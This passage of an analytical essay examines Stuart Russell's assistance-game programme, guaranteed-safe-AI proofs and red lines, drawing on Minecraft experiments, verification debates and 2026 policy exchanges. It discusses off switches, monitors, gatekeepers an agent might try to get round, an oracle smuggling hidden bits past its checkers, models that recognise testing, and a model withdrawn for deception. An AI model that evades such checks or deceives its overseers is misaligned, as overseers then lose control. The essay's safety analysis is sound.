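The table compares four of these with real people. Its middle column converts the paper's measure of accuracy, which I think uses natural logarithms, into the typical probability each model assigned to the actions of a person playing alone.

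| Simulated human | Probability given to real moves | House completed after 10 minutes alone |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 in 205,000 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 1 in 940 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1 in 7 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1 in 7 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The point-maximisers build far too fast and predict people very poorly. The pure imitator predicts people well, but its small errors accumulate and it ends up building much more slowly than a person. When the team tested each assistant with all eight simulated humans, the assistants trained with point-maximisers did worst and those trained with the combined models did best. This agrees with the earlier studies of wrong human models. It also shows that a few hours of recordings can be enough to make a usable human model for building houses.

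The team then recruited 16 people. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then once alone, once with the expert-imitating assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an experienced human helper, in an order that varied between participants. The participants didn't know which helper they had. They needed significantly fewer building moves with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

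### What the Minecraft result leaves open

The experiment answers the objection that nobody can solve an assistance game outside toy examples. It doesn't address the other objections, because it assumes that the problems they describe don't arise.

The houses in training and testing come from the same collection, so the assistant's expectations are accurate on average or, in Russell's terms, its prior has little bias. The prior's support is also wide in one respect, because the network never gives any type of block zero probability. But θ can describe only blocks, so it cannot express the preference of a player who enjoys building walls and wishes the assistant would leave them to her.

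The plan is also fixed throughout, so the assistant can't change what the player wants. Players could see it on the screen, so there was no doubt that they knew their own goal. The game has no off switch. Players can break the assistant's blocks but can't order it to stop, and the team didn't test whether it would obey such an order.

The approximation also matters, because the argument that a robot's value to people is never negative compares the best pair of strategies with an idle robot, and a trained network may not find the best pair. Two of the PPO assistants left the simulated human worse off than having no assistant, even though the game's prior was accurate. With no assistant, 70.8 per cent of the house was finished. The share fell to 62.4 per cent with an assistant rewarded only for its own moves, and to 67.9 per cent with one trained on the shared score.

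AssistanceZero also finds a good response to one fixed simulated human, whereas the programme's theorems about optimal play concern both players' strategies together. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied that joint problem in 2026. In each of many rounds, the human sees her current preference and moves, the assistant responds, and both see how many points they earned. They give each player a learning algorithm and prove that, in the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP = NP, which computer scientists generally believe is false.

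This is the kind of theorem the programme's researchers wanted, but it doesn't apply to anything like the Minecraft assistant. The running time is bounded by a power of the number of possible preferences, and that bound is useless when there are 10⁴⁰⁰ of them. The human also has to follow her assigned algorithm. Progress can be slow too, since halving the bound on the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about 4 times as many if the players have agreed on a code beforehand. For solutions that are provably good at a useful scale, the verdict is *accepted as an open problem*.

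Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, instead look for games that are easy to solve exactly. They describe a class in which the human's first informative move reveals her goal, so the robot needs to plan only one step under uncertainty. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two four-block shapes, and two blocks are already in place. Placing the next block at the side suits both shapes, while placing it on top suits only the common one. If the robot assumes that she acts as if alone and initially gives the rarer shape a probability of b, a block at the side raises this to at most

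2b / (1 + b).

This is below one half whenever b is below one third. The robot then completes the common shape whatever she does. A robot that expects her to signal assumes that if she wanted the common shape, she would have put the block on top, which is the clearer move. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean that she wants the rarer shape. The paper calls this robot corrigible because the human can always steer it to her goal. That is a narrower achievement than obeying an order to shut down, and it requires the robot to have considered her goal.

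### Assistance games with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues ended their paper with a plan for chatbots. The players' moves would be messages, θ would be a written description of a task, and language models would play the human and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They expected such an assistant to ask more questions. They also expected it to have less reason to deceive, because fooling the simulated user wouldn't fool the judge, but this holds only if the judge detects what the user misses.

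The closest work so far uses the same components without the training. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) observe that existing solvers can't handle goals written in ordinary language. Their system, REVOIR, has a language model write several guesses about what the user wants and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement is worth more than the user's time.

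For example, suppose the assistant is 70 per cent sure what the user wants, getting it right is worth 1, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1. If the assistant has only one try, acting is worth 0.7 and asking first is worth 0.9. If the user can correct a wrong result, acting is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so the assistant should act without asking. When a mistake does lasting damage, asking first is again better.

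On a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained specifically to ask questions. REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they reasoned harder. However, language models simulated all the users, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

In his 2024 talk, Russell said that replacing ChatGPT or Gemini was "still some distance away", although he called the early Minecraft results exciting. Later work hasn't achieved this. REVOIR relies on a language model to propose the goals, weigh them and score the results, so a mistake or bias in the model carries over into all three. In the same talk, Russell argued that training on human text gives such models human goals of their own, which would make them an awkward foundation for a machine that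 is supposed to have no goals of its own.

### Helping without guessing the goal

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes that an assistant should increase the human's "empowerment", meaning how much her actions affect what happens later, instead of inferring her rewards. If two doors lead to the same room, choosing between them gives her no control. If they lead to different rooms and she is equally likely to choose either, her choice carries one bit of information about where she ends up. The assistant tries to maximise the total of this information over time, so it might clear obstacles from her path without knowing where she is going.

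The researchers tested the method with a simulated cook in the video game Overcooked. The table shows the average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferring the cook's rewards | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, an assistant that inferred the cook's rewards did much worse than one that moved at random. This is good evidence that a poor guess about someone's goal can be worse than making no guess, but the comparison didn't include real people or a solver like AssistanceZero. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the same idea to coding assistants. It uses a language model's uncertainty to find the points where the programmer has a real decision to make, and trains the assistant to help her reach them.

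Empowerment avoids the need for a prior over goals, but its guarantee has conditions. The 2024 paper proves that raising empowerment raises a lower bound on the human's average reward if she is noisily rational, can reach every state, and has possible goals spread evenly over all states. The average is taken over possible goals, but a particular person may want something that narrows her options. The paper's example is a couple who want a child, which will leave them fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that maximised only empowerment might try to stop them.

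The method might not protect an off switch either, because it measures empowerment by what the human actually tends to do. If she presses the switch in one step out of a thousand, knowing whether she pressed it conveys at most 0.011 bits, about a ninetieth as much as an even choice between two doors. The assistant may therefore have little reason to keep the switch working, even though pressing it changes the future a great deal.

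## What would a red line require developers to prove?

REVOIR and the Minecraft assistant have to infer what someone wants before they can help. A developer can comply with a red line without knowing what anyone wants, because it only has to show that its system will never do certain things. In his July 2024 talk, Russell gave three examples: copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers, and advising terrorists on building biological weapons.

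Proving that an AI system won't cross a red line avoids most of the questions about human psychology that make assistance games difficult. But any proof about what the system will do in the world still depends on the developer's description of the world, which may be wrong. Someone also has to turn a phrase like "breaking into other computers" into a definition that a program can check.

### The plainly unsafe end

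Russell didn't ask developers to prove that their systems are safe. He thinks "safe" is too general to define, because its meaning depends on context and culture and its boundary is fuzzy. But some behaviours are so clearly unsafe that the fuzziness hardly matters. He wanted red lines clear enough that, ideally, a computer could detect violations. He also wanted them to be easy to defend politically, because he expected companies to lobby hard against them.

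Russell wanted AI developers to provide evidence of safety before their systems can be used, as makers of medicines, aircraft and nuclear power stations must. As a backup, he suggested a violation detector that nobody can remove and an off switch to use when it detects a violation.

There are good reasons to treat these as a backup. If an AI system has copied hospital records, switching it off doesn't get them back, and if it has copied itself, the copy keeps running. Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose 1,000 AI agents each take 1,000 online actions a day, one action in ten million is a break-in, and the detector wrongly flags one harmless action in 100,000. It will raise about ten false alarms a day and catch at most one real break-in every ten days, so about 99 alarms in 100 will be false. A company would be tempted to disconnect such a detector, which is one argument for making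 it impossible to remove.

### Chips that refuse to run unproved software

Some developers will ignore any rule, so Russell also wanted to make non-compliant software hard to run. At present, a computer runs almost any program it receives unless a virus scanner blocks it. He proposed instead using proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which each program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

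For example, a program that adds up a list of n numbers should never read memory outside the list. The proof could consist of three facts about the program's position counter: it starts at 1, goes up by 1 each time, and stops after n. The programmer has to find the proof, which can be hard, but the computer can easily check it, so nobody needs to trust the programmer or a certifying authority.

Russell would build the checker into hardware. He also suggested requiring that software not run on hardware without a checker, so that anyone who wanted the software would have to buy the new hardware.

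In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already proposed hardware of this kind and called provable safety the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. They wanted DNA synthesis machines and drones to require proofs too. They argued that no system, however intelligent, could do "what's provably impossible".

It's hard to see what proof developers could supply with a chatbot, though. A large language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications involving billions of numbers. Engineers could prove that a chip does this arithmetic correctly and still not know whether the resulting text will help a terrorist.

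Russell therefore recommended two kinds of AI that are easier to analyse. In "well-founded AI", engineers combine components they understand in ways they understand, for instance by writing probabilistic programs, so they can study the whole system as they would a nuclear power station. A "formal oracle" only chooses the next step in a mathematical argument from the steps that logic permits. Russell thought formal oracles would be reasonably easy to prove safe and could still be enormously valuable. He said they might be a third option if the world ever had to choose between shutting AI down and catastrophe.

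### A model, a specification and a verifier

Russell and 16 co-authors had described a more general scheme earlier that year in a position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically what would happen as a result of anything the AI system might do;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which results are acceptable;
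- a verifier, which checks the system against the specification, using the world model, and produces a proof that other people can check.

The developer rarely knows exactly how the world works, so the world model can include a whole set W of possibilities. For a red line, the verifier then has to establish that

Pr(the system crosses the line, if the world is w) ≤ ε for every w in W,

where ε is the highest probability that the specification allows.

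*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the paper's co-authors, stresses that a world model can be vague as long as all its claims are true. It might contain only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers call such a model a "sound over-approximation" because it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. If none of the allowed possibilities crosses the red line, the real system won't either.

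This improves on the robot's prior in an assistance game, where the robot averages over possible preferences and can get the weights wrong. The condition above has no weights, since it must hold for every w in W, so the developer only has to make sure that W includes the true w. But if the developer adds more possibilities to W to be safe, the verifier will reject more actions that would have been harmless.

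A guarantee can also be weaker than the word "never" suggests. The co-author's reply distinguishes several kinds:

- a proof that something never happens, for instance that two subsystems never run at the same time;
- a proof that its probability is below a fixed limit, such as 1 per cent;
- a proof that an estimate of the limit would eventually become correct if the computer ran for long enough.

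Only the first matches what people normally mean by a red line. If a regulator allowed each system up to a 1 per cent chance of crossing the line each year, and companies ran 1,000 systems, it would be accepting up to ten crossings a year on average.

The reply adds a safeguard for cases where the world model is wrong. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and if the two differ, a simpler, more cautious controller takes over. The verifier then only has to show that the cautious controller could still recover over the next couple of steps. This would suit an electricity grid, where the controller can shed load and bring the system back to normal. It would be less useful against a break-in, because a controller can't undo the theft of a password.

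*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also suggests how to close a gap in Russell's case for formal oracles. Russell said that these oracles can't lie to people or try to manipulate them. An oracle can't state a false conclusion if its inputs are true, but it may be able to choose between many correct answers. If a problem has 1,023 correct solutions, the choice of one of them, or of none, can convey ten bits of information that nobody asked for, and a clever system might use those bits to get hidden information past its checkers. The reply recommends proving that the solution is unique as well as correct. The system can then only provide the solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

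### Proofs, tests and treaties

Some statements on red lines don't require mathematical guarantees. Russell co-convened IDAIS, a series of international meetings of scientists on AI safety, according to The Trajectory's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, a podcast episode in which he argued for enforceable red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would also make developers responsible for showing that their systems won't cross the lines, but they could do so with "rigorous empirical evaluations", quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

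Developers would struggle to show by testing alone that a behaviour is extremely rare. To be 95 per cent confident that a system crosses a line less than once in a million tasks, a developer would need about three million independent tests with no crossings. Even then, the result would apply only to tasks like those tested, and an attacker would look for other kinds. Casper and Mindermann (2026) add, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, that some models now recognise when they are being tested, and that such behaviour has become "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". A sound proof would also cover the cases that were not tested.

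In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Russell's centre at Berkeley helped coordinate it, according to iHLS's *Global Initiative Calls for International Agreement on AI ‘Red Lines’ by 2026*. The Call doesn't commit to particular lines. Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines* lists candidates, including autonomous replication, mass surveillance and AI impersonation, and notes that a line could prohibit either what an AI system does or what people use it for. Russell's kind of proof applies mainly to what a system does. For example, a proof about face-recognition software can't establish whether a government will use it to find missing children or dissidents.

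In early December 2026, with less than a month to go, there was no sign of the agreement that the Call had asked for.

The Singapore Consensus, published that July, is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and Russell sat on its steering committee. Casper and Mindermann describe it as "not a policy document", so it doesn't commit any government to a red line. The main report has a section on verification, defined as assessing whether a system works as specified, but the executive summary doesn't mention mathematical guarantees. It prioritizes evaluations, safeguards for models that anyone can download, and methods for keeping control of AI. For biological weapons, the Consensus recommends studies of how much a model helps an attacker, along with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

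It also makes society's resilience to failures and misuse a separate research area, because a growing number of incidents have shown that prevention isn't enough. Studying resilience is sensible even for someone who wants proofs, but making it a separate area suggests that few of the contributors expect proofs soon.

### How to draw one line

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that does office work online, and it has to prove that the agent will never break into another computer.

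The obvious definition of a break-in is any access that the computer's owner hasn't permitted, but this definition is hard to work with. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gave the example of an old version of MySQL, a common database program, that may be running somewhere on the internet with an undiscovered bug. A sequence of ordinary requests might trigger the bug and let the agent in. To rule this out, the company would need a model of every server the agent might contact, including its bugs.

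So the company will look for a definition that it can actually check.

| How the company draws the line | What its world model must cover | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never gains access without permission | Every computer it can reach, with all its bugs | Little, if the model is right |
| The agent sends only approved requests to approved computers | The agent's own outgoing connection | An approved request triggers an unknown bug, or an email tricks someone |
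| The agent sends nothing | The hardware's connections | Someone carries its output to another computer |

The last version would make the agent useless for online work. The middle one is more promising. A small gatekeeper program could inspect every outgoing message and block anything not on the list. The company would have to prove things only about the gatekeeper and the hardware it runs on, and the proof would hold however clever the agent was.

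### The old objections, applied to break-ins

Under the middle definition, misspecification returns in two ways, and either can allow a break-in even when the proof is valid. The world model may be wrong, for example if it treats an approved request as harmless when a bug in the server makes it harmful. Or the line may be in the wrong place, for example if the agent can get a password by emailing a clerk without ever sending a forbidden request.

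Even a small chance of such a mistake matters more than how low a limit the company can prove. Suppose the company proves that the probability of a break-in is at most one in a million if its world model is sound, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important. The company can then claim only that the probability of a break-in is at most about 1 per cent. Proving a limit of one in a billion would hardly change that.

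*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* rightly asks whether anyone can enforce the boundary in arguments of this form without assuming what the guarantee was meant to establish. To put a request on the approved list, the company has to believe that no server will mishandle it, which is a large part of what the company was supposed to prove.

Still, a mistake in the gatekeeper is easier to correct than the sign error in Carey's robot, because the gatekeeper has no beliefs about what people want. If engineers discover the MySQL bug, they can take the request off the list, and nothing in the gatekeeper would make it resist. The gatekeeper resembles the small verified module that Carey asked for. But the agent behind it may well have a reason to get round it, so the gatekeeper and the chip have to withstand a capable opponent.

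The programme's researchers openly acknowledge this dependence on the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines its guarantee as relative to the model, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that no model is a perfect representation of the world. It also restricts the approach to AI that isn't capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles. A more capable system might break in by some physical route that nobody thought to include in W. For red lines, the verdict on misspecification is *accepted as a condition*.

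Human error matters much less. The agent can repeatedly misunderstand Harriet's taste in hotels without breaking into a computer, so the company doesn't need the factor P(a | θ) to prove that the agent respects the line. The company does need to define permission, since security firms break into their clients' computers at the clients' request. A digital signature from the owner would be enough. An owner who signs the wrong form may regret it, but the agent doesn't have to work out whether she meant to sign it.

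The trick email is the exception, because to prove that no email from the agent will persuade a clerk to reveal a password, the company would have to predict how clerks behave. The co-author concedes in the reply that guaranteed safe AI is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. The company could instead assume the worst case, in which a clerk will do anything an email asks, but then the agent couldn't write to anybody who has a password.

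Steve Omohundro, replying to Dickson in the comments, suggested that it would be better to design systems so that people can verify them. If logging in requires a physical key as well as a password, a clerk can't give access away by email, so the company no longer needs to model the clerk's gullibility. This works only for computers whose owners have made the change, and Omohundro expected a dangerous period while older systems remained vulnerable.

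Changing preferences hardly matter to a red line either. A break-in crosses it whether Harriet likes opera or jazz, so the agent can't make a break-in acceptable by changing her taste.

A red line against manipulation would require the company to define the difference between nudging Diana to exercise and turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which Carroll and colleagues showed can't be done from preferences alone. A line against AI impersonation is easier, because a gatekeeper could label every message as machine-written, though a labelled message can still manipulate.

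### The line against biological weapons

Of Russell's three examples, advising terrorists on biological weapons fits the scheme worst. A chatbot would give this advice in ordinary language, and a student and a terrorist might ask it the same question. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable.

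It suggests putting a line at the machines that make DNA instead. To prove that a virus can't infect people, researchers would check every protein the virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus in. The machines could then reject sequences for viruses that might infect people.

Dickson thinks a proof of harmlessness is far beyond current science. He argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus will do to someone is to simulate the virus and the person's whole body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

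The reply is stronger, at least in principle, because showing that a virus can't enter a person's cells doesn't require predicting how ill she would get. But the test would also ban some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. It covers only viruses that infect people, so a toxin or a crop disease would need a separate red line. The co-author admits that the larger defence built on this test, which includes a stock of antibodies against every threatening protein, is beyond current capabilities.

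### Can anyone supply the proof?

More broadly, Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the design of a computer that helped it land was free of certain errors, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

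This is a strong argument against Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote as if proofs could guarantee that an AI system never lies, escapes or invents a biological weapon. It's weaker against the later proposal, whose defenders promise bounds that hold in a stated model rather than complete safety. Their promise is more plausible because it's more limited, but a politician who hears that a system will "never" cross a red line may not realise that the promise applies only within a model.

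Dickson raises a different doubt, about how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, with no secret backdoors or manufacturing defects. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system, provided that people can also trust the hardware. Under a treaty, two rival countries could in theory check each other's proofs without revealing commercial or military secrets, which would be hard to do with test results. But each would first have to verify that the other's chips were genuine, which would probably require inspections.

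Mathematics also limits what anyone can verify. *The Verification Gap* cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. Omohundro answers this sort of objection by saying that nobody needs to verify every possible program. A chip that requires proofs can refuse any program without one, so the theorem means that some safe programs will never run, but it doesn't let unsafe ones through.

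Finding proofs is also becoming easier. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI could write formally verified code 82 per cent of the time in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and 27 per cent of the time in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. A checker for such proofs needs only about 300 lines of code. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and AI has since gone well beyond that level.

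Dickson had expected this kind of progress. He thought AI would help with proofs but much less with modelling and specification, where he saw the greatest difficulties. The office agent example supports him so far. A better theorem prover could verify the gatekeeper in an afternoon, but it couldn't find a bug in a server whose code isn't available to it. Where the code is available, AI might find many of those bugs. Casper and Mindermann report that new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Owners can use these findings to repair their software, but attackers can exploit the vulnerabilities until they do.

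Smith (2026), in *The Guarantee Is a Chimera*, objects to demanding a guarantee at all. Nobody can guarantee that a person will never cross a red line, and in his view the same reasons rule out a guarantee for neural networks.

This is a fair objection to any guarantee about what a network is inclined to do. But the proof would be about a gatekeeper, which limits what an AI agent can do whatever its inclinations. Bank vaults have time locks for the same reason, so that even a dishonest manager can't open one at night. Some jobs don't allow for a gatekeeper, however. A chatbot that discusses any subject with any stranger can do harm with its ordinary output, and nobody knows how to write a list of approved sentences.

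Russell would probably agree with Smith about today's chatbots. He told his audience that companies can't make high-confidence statements about their systems because they have chosen a technology that doesn't allow it. In his parable, the aircraft industry gives up on machines and breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The regulator won't certify the birds because, in tests, they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. The breeders then lobby to abolish the regulations.

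## Is the turn to red lines a retreat?

In Russell's parable about the birds, the industry is at fault for choosing a technology that nobody can vouch for, so somebody has to stop the birds from carrying passengers. A sceptic could say instead that Russell hoped in 2019 for a proof that machines would make people better off, that critics pointed out how much such a proof would have to assume, and that by 2024 he was asking developers to prove only that their machines wouldn't do a few terrible things.

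The evidence mostly supports Russell's version. He hasn't given up the larger aim, and he wrote in 2022 that good design wouldn't be enough on its own. But he then expected regulators to require a particular kind of machine, and he now wants them to forbid certain behaviours, partly because that kind of machine isn't ready.

### Three readings

The turn to red lines could be a *retreat*, in which the programme narrowed its aim from machines that benefit people to machines that avoid some named harms because it couldn't meet the objections. It could be a *complement*, with assistance games telling engineers what to build and red lines stopping anyone from releasing something worse. Or it could be a *response to events*, since companies built language models, which don't solve assistance games, and governments needed rules for the systems people were using.

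| | Retreat | Complement | Response to events |
|---|---|---|---|
| When concern about rules appears | After the objections | Alongside the design | After language models |
| Reason given | Weaknesses in the theory | Good design doesn't stop bad actors | Nobody can vouch for current systems |
| Research on assistance games | Stops or slows | Continues | Continues |
| If every company built assistance-game machines | Red lines still needed | Red lines still needed against misuse | Red lines mostly unnecessary |

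More than one reading can be true, and some of the evidence fits all of them. Critics had published the objections about shutdown and human error by 2017, long before Russell's 2024 talk. But his own group showed in 2024 that a perfectly informed machine can still have reason to influence people's preferences, so the dates are compatible with a retreat.

The content of the proposal doesn't settle whether the turn to red lines is a retreat. A red line against breaking into computer systems requires neither a model of human error nor a theory of changing preferences, and nobody knows how to supply either. Someone retreating from assistance games would choose such a rule, but so would a regulator who wanted one that inspectors could check.

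Russell's stated reasons are also weak evidence against a retreat, because people seldom announce one. His research is better evidence, because he would probably have stopped working on assistance games if he had concluded they were a dead end. In 2025 and 2026 he co-wrote the Minecraft paper, the theorems about learning algorithms for assistance games, and the study of people who are still finding out what they like. The last appeared almost two years after the talk.

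### What changed after 2022

Near the end of *If We Succeed*, Russell doubted that humanity would be "home free" even if researchers overcame every technical obstacle. Someone who wanted to take over the world might remove the safety features and release a badly designed system, and given the world's record against malware, Russell had little hope of preventing this. He also worried that people would ask for machines that were slightly too helpful and would slowly lose the ability to run their own civilisation.

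Both worries concern machines deliberately built differently, so no theorem about properly built machines could remove them. Russell published the essay in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. This supports the complement reading, because he saw the need for enforcement before the language-model boom and for a reason unrelated to flaws in the theory.

But in that essay he proposed design templates rather than red lines. Researchers would agree on templates for provably beneficial AI, and policymakers would use them to decide what to require. He expected companies to want strict standards early, because one bad failure could damage a whole industry. He also predicted that over the next decade AI would move away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one large network learns a whole task from data. It would return to systems made of separate parts with clear meanings, which engineers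 can analyse more easily.

The prediction has until 2032 to come true, but so far the leading companies have gone the other way. CNN (2023) reported in May that Russell thought nobody could tell whether large language models were safe, because nobody understood how they worked or whether they had learned goals of their own. He wanted to rebuild AI on a different foundation. CNN pointed out that this wouldn't solve the problem of misuse.

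Russell's view of commercial incentives also changed. In 2022 he thought that self-interest would push companies towards strict standards. In February 2026 he told the news agency AFP that he believed the heads of the main AI companies all wanted to "disarm", but that none could do so alone because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). This is the clearest change of mind in his statements since the book, but it concerns how companies behave, not whether assistance games work.

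His sense of urgency also grew, for reasons drawn from events. In the 2025 interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he said that the threat felt "quite a lot closer" than it had four years earlier. According to AInauten's *Will it take a 'Chernobyl-scale disaster' for us to regulate AI?*, a summary of his June 2026 Guardian article, he took reports of self-improving AI and autonomous cyberattacks as warnings.

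In his 2024 talk, Russell proposed both assistance games and red lines. He said it was in people's best interest to build assistance-game machines and deploy them if possible. He justified red lines by the industry's resistance to any rule that demanded high-confidence statements. He also wanted new companies, on the scale of the existing ones, to produce provably safe AI. He would be unlikely to ask for such companies if he had given up on the idea that provably safe AI could be built.

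Still, the order of Russell's plan had changed. In 2022 the rules were supposed to follow from the design, but by 2024 he was asking for the rules without waiting for the design. If a Berkeley laboratory had had an assistance-game chatbot as capable as ChatGPT in 2023, regulators could have required other companies to use its design, with red lines as a backup. No such chatbot existed, partly because nobody could solve assistance games at that scale and partly because nobody had a good enough model of the people it would serve.

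The retreat reading is right that the critics had identified real reasons why the programme had no product to offer when governments began to look for one. But Russell gave up a plan for a design standard while keeping the goal that the standard was meant to serve.

### One in 100 million

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers slow down (Amodei, 2026). He described three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two, if spent well on alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk.

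Russell replied in The Guardian. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the article, he objected to making safety depend on how much time a slowdown happens to provide. An aircraft may enter service once it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, however long that takes. He also saw some common ground with Amodei, who had written that a model reaching a given level of capability should need certificates showing that it meets set safety criteria. Russell considered this to be, in effect, the red-lines approach.

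He also argued that the risk of losing control of superintelligent systems should be about one in 100 million a year, not the one in ten or one in five that some company heads estimate. If a loss of control killed all eight billion people, his limit would still allow an average of 80 deaths a year.

No test could show that a system meets this limit. To be 95 per cent confident from operating experience alone, a developer would need about 300 million years without a loss of control. A proof could provide that confidence, but only if the chance of a fatal error in its assumptions were as small as the limit.

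The same standard would be very hard for an assistance game to meet. In Carey's simplest example, the sign error leads to disaster in half the cases. If one person played that game once a year, the chance of such a programming error would have to be below one in 50 million to stay within Russell's limit.

If the programme were retreating, we would expect it to ask for less. Russell's September demand was narrower than "make people better off" but wider than his three examples from 2024. His 2019 book, subtitled *AI and the Problem of Control*, is about losing control. To prove that people will keep control, a developer would have to show either that people can still switch the machine off or that it lacks the power to do serious harm if they can't. The objections about the off switch apply in full to the first kind of proof.

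However, the certification rule requires companies to prove that their machines are under control, whereas in 2019 Russell hoped that researchers in his own programme would one day prove that theirs were beneficial. Demanding a proof is much easier than finding one, and a critic could fairly point out that Russell was asking companies for something his own field couldn't yet provide.

Aviation regulators can likewise refuse to certify an aircraft without knowing how to build a better one, but they know that some aircraft will pass. If no advanced AI system can meet the limit, requiring certification amounts to a ban, and Russell seems willing to accept that. InternetUA reports that he defended humanity's right to stop a technology that becomes unacceptably dangerous. In the 2024 talk he had already said that the alternative to provably beneficial AI was "the DUNE option", after Frank Herbert's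 novels, in which people have outlawed thinking machines.

Russell and Amodei also disagree about what safety research can do with extra time. Amodei called current models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well, and he wanted time to study them. In 2024 Russell described the idea of "making AI safe" as a conceptual trap. He said it puts researchers in the position of people who find an alien spaceship on Earth and have to make whatever is inside it safe. On that view, more time to study the models might not help.

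A red line doesn't settle this disagreement. If Anthropic could prove that a language model would stay within the limits, the model would pass, even though nobody had designed it to be uncertain about human preferences. The 2019 programme recommended a way to build AI, but the certification rule leaves that choice to the companies. Russell evidently expects, though, that they would have to abandon their present methods to comply.

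### Is perfect alignment unattainable?

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reported that the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than its predecessors. In an October interview with The Information, published as *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, Russell responded, "I think it's about time".

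InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), an account of the interview, describes a more limited claim than its headline suggests. The headline sounds like a concession, since it's hard to see what provably beneficial AI could mean if aligning machines with human goals is impossible. Russell said that he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. People had come to think that the only solution was a machine that knows exactly what they want and helps them get it, a goal he considered unattainable. He also rejected the idea that engineers could align a machine once and then leave it to run.

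This repeats the second of his 2019 principles, that machines should be uncertain about human preferences. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) had already reported his argument that nobody could list every goal and exception and give each the right weight. By 2023 he was objecting to the word "alignment".

The idea is as old as the term "alignment", which Russell regrets and which was a poor name for it from the start. *AI and Uncertainty* traces the idea to a winter evening in 2014, when Russell was on the Paris Metro, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on his way to rehearse it with a choir. He thought that machines should support moments like that one. Instead of giving a machine an objective and stepping back, designers would have to build systems that work with people on complicated, changing goals.

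According to InternetUA, he was also still making the book's case against fixed objectives in the October interview, using King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, as a warning. The Information lists assistance games among the interview's topics. This suggests he was defending the programme rather than withdrawing it.

He seems to have strengthened the second principle. In the book, the machine was *initially* uncertain, and a robot that kept learning would eventually stop deferring. If perfect knowledge is unattainable, some uncertainty will always remain. That might seem to solve the problem of fully updated deference, since a machine that never finishes learning would always have a reason to ask.

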